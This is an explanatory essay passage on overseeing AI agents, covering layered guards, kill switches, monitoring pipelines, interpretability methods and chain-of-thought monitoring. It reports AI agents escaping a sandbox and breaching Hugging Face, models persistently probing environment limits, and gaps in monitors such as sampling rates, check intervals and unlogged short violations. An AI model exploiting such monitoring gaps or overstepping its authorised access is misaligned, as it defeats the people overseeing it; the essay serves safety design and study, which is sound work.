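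Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, guard against relying on it too much, and interpret, disregard, or override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. None of these abilities requires an explanation of the model's weights. However, overseers must also be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, which is hard when its developers are still discovering them.

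An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and Article 14 sets no deadline for stopping even a high-risk system. ISO/IEC say control should ideally be transferred within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. Someone still has to turn these provisions into requirements that an engineer can check.

### Requirements for the coding agent

To support the earlier requirement that the agent never act outside the systems its user has authorised, a developer could set four requirements on parts of the system other than the model. The five-minute figure in the last row is only an example.

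| Requirement | How an engineer checks it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials open only the systems listed for the task, and expire when it ends. | Try to reach other systems from the agent's account. Every attempt must fail. | The agent does damage inside a permitted system. |
| A person confirms each irreversible step, such as deleting data or publishing software. | Request each such step without a confirmation. The tool must refuse. | The person approves without reading. |
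| A stop order cuts off the model's output and revokes its credentials. | Order stops at random moments during realistic work. | A program that the agent has already started keeps running. |
| At most five minutes pass between a forbidden action and the halt. | Stage forbidden actions, including at night, and time the response. | The agent does the damage in the first minute. |

These checks do not depend on what the agent believed or intended. They also avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as "authorised", because they enforce a cruder rule. If the agent finds a password to another team's database, the network blocks the connection, and nobody has to judge whether the user would have minded. But the network also blocks connections the user would have wanted, and each exception that makes the agent more useful makes the system rely more on the model's judgement.

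The guard should control what the agent's account can do, because the wording of a command is a poor guide to its effect. A filter that looks for the word "delete" will miss a short program that erases files without using that word. It is safer to give the account no right to delete anything and to send deletions through a separate tool that waits for a person's approval. If requests come too often, the person will stop reading them, so the tool should require approval only for steps that nobody can undo. Somebody has to list those steps, and the list can be incomplete, like the red team's list of attacks.

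Stopping an agent safely also takes some design. A halt in the middle of a payment could deduct money from one account without crediting the other. To prevent this, engineers can group related changes into what ISO/IEC calls an atomic operation, which the system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform, so that a stop never leaves half of them in place. This works for the company's own database but not for an email the agent has already sent.

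A controller also needs reliable records of what the agent has done. OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend keeping agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof form, for instance in storage where records can't be changed once written, according to The Indian Express. The same precaution would suit a deployed coding agent.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the model makes a harmful error on 1 task in 100, and a guard misses 1 error in 1,000. The chance that an error gets through on a given task seems to be

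1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

At a million tasks a day, the combined system produces ten harmful errors daily, compared with ten thousand for the model alone, even though neither part is especially good.

This calculation depends on where the second number came from. The exact formula is

P(harm) = P(model errs) × P(guard misses, given that the model errs)

The last term refers to the errors this model actually makes, but testers usually measure a guard on known errors. To use that measurement here, they must assume that the guard's failures are independent of the model's, meaning that whatever causes the model's error does not also make the guard more likely to miss that error.

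Suppose instead that 95% of the model's errors are ordinary ones, of which the guard misses 1 in 1,000, and that the other 5% come from situations that also confuse the guard, so that it misses half of them. The guard's miss rate is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.026

and the chance of harm is about 0.00026, or 1 in 3,850. A million tasks a day now produce about 260 harmful errors, 26 times as many as before. Nearly all of them come from the shared weakness, so improving the guard on ordinary errors would hardly help.

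Adding a second guard of the same kind helps much less than one would expect. If all failures were independent, two guards would reduce the risk to 1 in 100 million. But if each guard misses half of the difficult errors, and those misses are independent of each other, both guards miss a quarter of the difficult errors and the risk is about 1 in 8,000. Two identical guards that miss exactly the same errors provide no more protection than one.

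A guard that is itself an opaque model is likely to share weaknesses with the model it watches. Both have usually learned from much of the same text by similar methods, and the same company may have trained them. The same ambiguous permission or misleading document can therefore cause both to make mistakes. An engineer can check that a car's two braking circuits don't share a pipe, but nobody can yet inspect two large networks well enough to rule out shared weaknesses. Testers have to estimate the overlap from the errors they find.

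Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes an example of this arrangement, in which a second model reviews everything a frontier model does during reinforcement learning and raises an alert if it detects a problem. According to the article, the reviewer has the same context that the agent had when it acted. It needs that context to judge whether an action was permitted, but it is also exposed to anything misleading there. A model can still be a useful guard because it can notice deception that no simple rule would catch, but it would be a mistake to multiply its miss rate by other failure rates as though the failures were independent.

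Simple guards have less in common with the model, but they face a different problem when the model is persistent. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that earlier models would simply stop when they hit the limits of their environment, whereas a new one, trained for long tasks, could keep trying and find weaknesses to exploit. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a guard, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is

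1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

Limits on the system around a model protect against abilities that nobody foresaw, except the ability to break those limits, which developers have to test for separately. The limits rely on software such as firewalls and operating systems, and Claude Mythos Preview found previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system. A model that learns from its failed attempts may also get better at breaking the limits.

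### OpenAI's layers after the Hugging Face breach

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a test environment failed to isolate OpenAI's agents from the internet. Diario TI reported that OpenAI also had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. The incident is strong evidence against relying on a sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) alone, but weaker evidence against layered protection, because monitoring, one of the most relevant layers, was missing.

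OpenAI drew a similar conclusion in its November account of how it manages frontier risk, writing that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models". The company now uses four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert somebody who can intervene.

The balance between the layers changes as a model moves toward release. During training, when OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, restricts their privileges, runs them in virtual machines isolated from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, which is a sensible way to test containment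 against attackers as capable as the models inside. But a later, better model may still find a weakness that these teams miss.

### How quickly people can intervene

The time to intervention is the time it takes to detect a problem, decide what to do, and stop the model. OpenAI has published figures for each step, though from only a few cases.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes monitoring in successive stages. The first stage, which takes the least compute, uses activation probes to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent examines suspicious cases before the system decides whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity the probes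 pass as harmless. A forbidden action that the probes miss therefore has a 5% chance of being reviewed, though an agent that takes twenty such actions has about a 64% chance of having at least one reviewed.

Frontier reinforcement learning runs do not use the probes. Instead, the reviewer checks every run directly at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving toward checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even with a perfect reviewer, an agent that misbehaved just after one check could then have half an hour before the next, so these checks could not guarantee the five-minute limit in the coding agent's requirements.

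One published detection time comes from a replay in which OpenAI ran its current monitors on the recorded behaviour from July. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point, according to Business Today. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied, and has published no independent validation. The recorded agents also couldn't adapt to the new monitors, and the replay didn't test whether anyone would have acted on the alert.

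The other time comes from a real case in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Detection took only a small part of the nearly three hours, during which an agent issuing a command every ten seconds would have issued about a thousand. IT之家 reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

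Both figures also cover only incidents that OpenAI knows about. An incident that no monitor or person noticed has no detection time, so the average could be short even if many incidents were missed.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that stops research jobs. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing any output. Once somebody orders a stop, the model can keep producing output for that job for at most 35 seconds, because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the mechanism in the software that runs the models because researchers' own code is decentralised and changes often. If Control Room becomes unavailable, all requests are denied.

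This is close to the small, uniform and conventional guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. It also meets ISO/IEC's second condition more firmly than telling the agent to stop, since the agent has no part in carrying it out. But the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running without the model, and that OpenAI has published neither independent performance results nor usage figures for the system. Outsiders may soon learn more about the monitoring, since METR is to assess it in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

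### When the model needs wider access

A sealed environment is practical for training, but customers buy a coding agent to work on real systems. IT之家 reported that once OpenAI's employees start using a model internally, they can give it access to the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, along with system-level controls and monitoring. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, OpenAI gives the model more credit in its safety argument when the model's mistakes can affect more people.

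Developers can postpone the need to trust a model's judgement by keeping its permissions narrow and accepting a less useful product. This tradeoff is reasonable for some tasks, since an agent that repairs websites doesn't need to publish software or read the payroll. Narrow permissions are much less attractive for an agent that investigates faults across a whole company, because it needs broad access and has to judge what to touch. Its operators need a reason to trust that judgement.

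## The case for reading the internals of trained models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. Dario Amodei argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers should be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would show tendencies such as deception before they cause harm. The startup Goodfire, in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box. Goodfire's business is interpretability, so it has an interest in the answer, but the main argument for looking inside a model doesn't depend on who makes it.

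### Why passing tests leaves the mechanism open

Any finite set of tests is compatible with many different models. Suppose testers try a set of inputs T, and two models f and g behave identically on all of them:

f(x) = g(x) for every x in T

Two models can give the same outputs on every test input and still behave very differently on other inputs. Test results alone can't show which of the two a developer has built, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. More tests rule out more candidates, but users can send a language model far more inputs than anyone could ever try.

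Imagine two coding agents that find a password to another team's database in each of 10,000 tests, and stop to ask every time. One stops because the user's permission doesn't cover the database, and the other because the testers gave all their databases names beginning with "test". Both get a perfect score, but at a company with ordinary database names, the second agent would use the password without asking. A tester could catch this by changing the names, but would first have to suspect that the names mattered. An engineer who could see what the agent's decision depended on could find the problem without suspecting it beforehand.

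OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a method for picturing what a network's neurons respond to together. Researchers used it to see how an image classifier told woks from frying pans. Most of what they found was sensible, such as that woks are rounder and deeper, but the classifier also treated noodles as evidence of a wok. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. Noodles really are more common in woks, so ordinary test photographs would rarely expose this flaw, and the researchers needed to look inside the network to know which test to run.

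Knowing the mechanism also makes ordinary tests more informative, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation about failure-free hours. Interpretability could in principle give AI developers some of the design knowledge that aircraft engineers already have.

In the wok example, inspection uncovered a fault, but a safety case usually needs evidence that serious faults are absent. Ruling out every bad shortcut requires a nearly complete view of the network, whereas a partial view is enough to find one. The methods below differ a lot in how much of the network they cover.

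### Linear probes

A linear probe checks a model's activations for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, runs the model on both, and records the activations h at some layer. A short fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b for the formula

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the concept is present.

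Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons, whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 on texts about cats. If the fitted weights are 4, −3 and 1, and b is −2, a text with these average activations scores 3.2 − 0 + 0.35 − 2 = 1.55, so p is about 0.82. Another text with activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 scores −3.1, so p is about 0.04.

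The method assumes that the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the two sets of texts differ in little besides that concept. The second assumption is easy to violate. If every example of unauthorised work mentions a password, the probe may learn to detect passwords instead.

For the coding agent, a probe could support an alarm that goes off when the agent's activations appear to represent its action as unauthorized. The developer could train the probe on pairs of tasks with the same files and commands, where the user permits database access in one task and forbids it in the other. The requirement might be that the alarm catch 95% of staged violations and go off on at most 1 in 1,000 permitted actions. If the agent took a million actions a day and 100 of them were violations of this kind, an alarm that just met this requirement would catch about 95 and raise roughly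 1,000 false alarms. A person or another system would have to sort through the alarms, as the reviewing model does in OpenAI's monitoring.

An alarm like this would be valuable because the agent's own account of what it believed is weak evidence. But the alarm can only detect an agent that knows it is overstepping. It might not have flagged the Anthropic model that mistook a real company for part of its exercise, so the agent would still need the limits on its credentials.

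### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, so it is poorly suited to finding emergent capabilities. To find concepts that nobody listed, researchers need to divide the activations into meaningful parts without choosing the parts themselves. Single neurons are often unsuitable as these parts because many appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

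The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been superposition. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, superposition occurs when a network linearly represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept or property of the input. Polysemanticity is an observation about individual neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause.

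Here is how a network could store three concepts in two numbers. Give each concept a direction in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- cat = (1, 0)
- car = (−0.5, 0.87)
- bread = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the concepts that are present by adding their directions together. To read a concept back, it multiplies each stored number by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero.

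| Concepts present | Stored numbers | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reading is perfect when one concept is present, too weak when two are, and cancels out when all three are. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text. Each neuron looks hard to interpret because it mixes concepts. The first, for example, has a positive value for cats and negative values for cars and bread. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons, to see whether it would use a similar scheme.

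A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It is a second, much simpler network that takes in the activations h and turns them into a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

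‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total strength of the active features.

The toy example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the autoencoder receives the point (−0.5, 0.87), which the network uses for "car". It could rebuild the point exactly from one feature pointing left with strength 0.5 and another pointing up with strength 0.87, for a total of 1.37. A single feature pointing in the direction of "car" also rebuilds it exactly, with a total of 1. If all feature directions have the same length, the penalty favours the single feature, even though the autoencoder was not given the label "car". The autoencoder would return three unnamed features, and a person or another model would name them by looking at the texts on which each is active.

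Bricken and colleagues extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer model this way. A developer of the coding agent could require reviewers to use this method before release to examine the features most active in a sample of the agent's realistic work and investigate any that nobody expected. If the agent had learned to persuade help desks to reset passwords, which the red team missed, the review might reveal a feature for gaining a stranger's trust.

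That review assumes that the model's concepts are straight directions, that few are active at once, that people have labelled them correctly, and that nothing important is in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model got different maps, and a feature labelled "God" could be active on text with no evident connection to religion. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark.

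### Causal tests

A feature can be active without affecting anything. A speedometer needle rises with the speed of the car, but pushing it with a finger doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether a feature is more than a needle, researchers change it and watch what the model does. If d is the feature's direction and f its current strength, they can remove it or add more of it:

h′ = h − f·d (removal)

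h′ = h + α·d (addition)

The rest of the network then runs on h′ instead of h. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic's researchers boosted a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude. The model then brought up the bridge in its answers, even when it was irrelevant, until the researchers reversed the boost.

This test measures how a model's behaviour on a set of prompts changes when a feature is altered. Its main assumption is that the altered activations still resemble natural ones, since a large enough change will disrupt any network. If removing a feature has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may do the same work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

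A developer who proposes the alarm described above should have to run this test on it. In a sandbox, the developer would add the "not permitted" direction while the agent does permitted work, which should make the agent stop and ask. Removing the direction during forbidden work should make the agent more likely to go ahead. If neither change has an effect, the probe may have found something that merely accompanies forbidden tasks in the training examples. The alarm might still work for a while, but there would be little reason to expect it to work on other kinds of tasks.

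### Attribution graphs

Causal tests show that a part matters but not how the parts work together to produce an answer. Attribution graphs trace a single answer back through the network to the words of the prompt. Researchers usually build one as follows:

1. They train a replacement for each layer's neurons, made of sparse features like those of an autoencoder, which imitates what the layer does to its input.
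2. They run the prompt and record which features are active. For this prompt they add back whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that the final answer matches the original model's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. With some parts of the computation held fixed, the contribution is the strength of the earlier feature times the weight of the connection.
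4. They discard the weak connections, group similar features and name the groups.

Anthropic's researchers used the technique on a couplet. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to TIME, they found that features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were already active at the break between the lines, and that the model wrote the second line to lead to "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose its words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Reading the output alone could not have shown whether the model had planned the rhyme.

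The graph describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer in a different way from the original model. Researchers therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it causally on the original. If the model planned "rabbit" in advance, suppressing that feature at the line break should change how the next line ends. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They built a method that traces answers directly through the neurons, without a replacement model.

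Because each graph explains one answer to one prompt, the technique suits investigations better than continuous monitoring. The coding agent's developer could be required to produce a graph after every serious violation. If the agent used another team's password, investigators would want to know whether the user's prohibition had influenced the decision but been outweighed, or had no influence. The first would suggest that the agent weighs its goals badly and the second that it lost track of its instructions, and these problems need different fixes.

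### Models that describe activations in words

Reading graphs and naming features takes skilled people a long time. In a newer approach, researchers train a second model to do the reading. It takes in activations from the first model and a question such as "What is the user's goal?", and writes an answer. The researchers train it on activations from texts whose content they already know, so they can reward correct answers. They then ask it about activations for which they don't know the answer.

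The approach can handle questions that nobody prepared a probe for, but it assumes that a describer trained on checkable questions is also reliable on uncheckable ones. Nobody can check the answer to "Does the agent believe it has permission?" as they can check the answer to "Is this text in French?". The describer is also a black-box model, and it could guess a plausible answer from the topic. One test is to give it activations from a task that looks the same but has the opposite permission, and see whether its answer changes.

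The developer could require a description of the agent's activations before each irreversible step, and have a person review any description that mentions a missing permission. Because the descriptions might be guesses, the developer should use them only to trigger a review, never to approve an action.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and replacement models because they thought individual neurons were unreadable. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early. He reinterprets evidence he helped produce, the most famous example being a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. If so, it should respond to other V shapes too. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural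 Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

Cammarata attributes most apparently muddled neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches out from its first meaning into related ones during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Superposition would group things because they rarely occur at the same time, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from the grouping. Recursive generalization groups things because their meanings are related, and a patient researcher can find out how.

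He tested this by changing the network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He reports that 99 to 100% of them were once the network used later improvements in architecture, with the same size and training data. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons made them respond to unrelated things, neurons in the smaller versions should have combined more unrelated things. Instead they covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. This is his best evidence against superposition in that model, though an image classifier performs a much narrower task than a language model.

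*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) explained the same network differently. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and treated superposition as the likely reason for the polysemantic neurons there. Lecomte had proposed another cause, that polysemantic neurons arise by accident during training even when a network has enough neurons.

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how far into weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing, and that readers should treat them as a rough guide.

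The figure looks like a dramatic jump from the result of Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, which could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, objects that the two results aren't directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise. But the tools improved and the standard may have loosened, and the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

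Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Part of this dispute is about words, because a unit can meet one criterion for having a single meaning and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, including that the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, that a short description fits it, and that it plays one causal role.

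*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), Goodfire's companion paper of 10 November, used tests that depend less on anyone's opinion of what counts as one concept. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" sections. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those sections raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant causal role. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

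These results support much of Cammarata's hypothesis, but they have limits that matter for safety. Random text is an easy alternative, since most of it is unrelated to the neuron's topic. A small rise in average loss could also hide large changes on rare inputs. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to separate a neuron's mixed meanings. Its explanations were more accurate than single-pass descriptions on three open language models, which suggests that one short summary often leaves something out.

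As part of an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap studied neurons by their outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. They interpreted these patterns with a tool called the J-lens and tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output only adds the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This fits a remark by Cammarata, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that he now thinks of neurons less as nouns and more as "control flow".

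Even if individual neurons were readable, the residual stream could still be in superposition. *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, a forum discussion, separates the claim that single neurons do several things from the claim that the residual stream represents more things than it has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream. If 70% of the neurons each had a meaning of their own, about 215,000 meanings would have to share those 1,600 dimensions. Probes and describers, which often read the stream directly, would still have to deal with the overlap.

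Nanda's other objection is that researchers may understand something of what each neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons also act in combination. He worries, for example, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and nobody will inspect them all. In the coding agent, researchers could understand the neurons for "password", "other team" and "continue" individually and still miss the violation, which would lie in how the model combined them.

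Cammarata expects the opposite difficulty to ease with time. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed limits where the others can go, and thinks mapping a whole network may turn out easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception. He also suggests that studying networks this way might be most of what researchers need, but he labels only that further claim highly speculative. If he is right about mapping, the alarm on the coding agent could rely on the particular neurons that represent a user's permission and the circuits that read them, instead of a single direction fitted to examples.

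A developer who relied on such a map would have to show that each description covers both the usual and unusual behaviour of its neuron. Tigges and colleagues' appendix includes a neuron for Colorado that occasionally plays a different role related to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would be right almost every time the neuron fired. If a neuron in the permission circuit had a similar second role, its description could pass nearly every check and still be wrong on the rare task where the agent oversteps.

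## The case for building models whose reasoning people can read

Some researchers would build models that people can follow from the start rather than explain opaque ones after training, because a description of a trained network can be right almost every time and still fail on the rare task that matters. Cynthia Rudin (2018) warned in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining black-box models, instead of building interpretable ones, is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

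Researchers explain an opaque model by producing a simpler account of what it does. If the account agreed with the model on every input, people could use it instead of the model. If it doesn't, it misdescribes some decisions, and nobody can tell from the account which ones. An account that matches the model on 99% of a million daily decisions is wrong about 10,000 of them. In a model whose reasoning people can read, the account and the decision come from the same calculation, so they can't disagree. Engineers could then once again inspect the design, as they do with brakes and aircraft engines.

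Rudin's examples came from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. In tasks like these the question is fixed, the input is often a short table of facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, and a few short rules may do about as well as a large network. Nobody knows how to write such rules for an open-ended task like repairing a website. Her argument therefore gives a good reason to want legible models, but little evidence that anyone can build a general-purpose one. Attempts to make language models legible have so far made only parts of their computation readable.

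### Forcing a decision through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, the developer splits a decision into two stages:

c = g(x)

y = f(c)

The network g turns the input x into scores c for concepts people named in advance, and a simple rule f makes the decision y from those scores alone. A model that grades knee X-rays, for example, might first score bone spurs and the width of the joint, then compute the grade from those scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the grade changes.

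The coding agent could decide whether to run a command based on three scores: whether the user supplied the credential, whether the task covers the system, and whether someone can undo the command. If the rule required at least 0.9 on each and the scores were 0.97, 0.04 and 0.90, the agent would stop, and a reviewer would see that it stopped because the second score was too low.

The first stage is still an opaque network, so it can take the same kind of shortcut as the agent that relied on names beginning with "test". The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. If developers train both stages together, the difference between permission scores of 0.91 and 0.93 may come to encode something unrelated to permission. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent this. Like a probe, a bottleneck covers only concepts that somebody chose beforehand. It could work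 for the narrow task of deciding whether to act, but a few dozen named concepts can't represent everything an agent needs to write a program.

### Removing most of the connections

A weight-sparse transformer doesn't require anyone to choose concepts. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and each neuron in an ordinary, dense one connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI with most weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, which a person might be able to trace.

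To measure the gain, the researchers took sparse and dense models with comparable pretraining loss and cut away parts of each until only a minimal circuit was left, meaning a set of connected parts that can perform a given task alone, such as closing a bracket. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Matching the loss mattered because a worse model might have simpler circuits just by doing less. Removing only the circuit from the full network severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. These results cover only simple behaviours.

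The main drawback of networks with few working connections is inefficiency. Manufacturers design AI chips to multiply full blocks of numbers, so the scattered zeros that represent missing connections save little computation. Such a network also has to be much larger than an ordinary one to predict text equally well. Building a frontier-scale model this way would be very expensive.

Gao and colleagues therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. Researchers can study a behaviour in the sparse model and then look for it in the dense one. But the dense model still produces the outputs, so the sparse one is again an approximate explanation of the kind Rudin wanted to avoid.

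A July 2026 successor, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined whether people can explain single weights. In sparse models, including one trained on code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed its checks, far more than in dense models. This is a stricter standard than a readable circuit, because one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. However, the dense comparison model, Pythia-70m, has about 70 million weights, and frontier models are vastly larger.

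### Why hard tasks make models write down their reasoning

Frontier models already have one readable part, the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Developers introduced it to make models more capable, and it was lucky that people could also read it.

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. While working on one token it can use results from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the calculation eventually runs out of layers. To continue, the model has to write a token and feed it back in at the bottom. Suppose that each layer completes one step. A problem with k dependent steps then takes a model with L layers at least

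⌈k / L⌉ passes

where the brackets mean rounding up, and the model has to write something between one pass and the next. For 1,000 steps and 100 layers, that is ten passes with nine written results in between. Real layers don't divide up the work so neatly, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws on earlier experiments with the same implication: on sufficiently difficult tasks, the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation.

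The text is informative in those cases because the later steps depend on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), some forty researchers from the main AI companies and several institutes recommended investing in this kind of monitoring. They called it imperfect, since some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, and warned that it might be fragile.

The argument from necessity covers only tasks hard enough to require written reasoning. An agent planning a break-in at another company over several days would probably have to write down some of the plan. Using a password from a configuration file takes very few steps, so the agent could do it without writing anything about permission. The chain of thought is therefore least dependable for detecting some of the most ordinary violations of the requirement that the coding agent stay within its authorised systems.

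Korbak's second reason for optimism, given in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), is that models struggle to leave information out of their reasoning even when users tell them to. He also listed four developments that could end the opportunity to monitor that reasoning. The text could drift away from legible English. Developers could train directly on how the reasoning looks. Training aimed at something else could change the reasoning indirectly, or developers could move to designs in which models reason in activations instead of text.

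### Whether the text gives the real reasons

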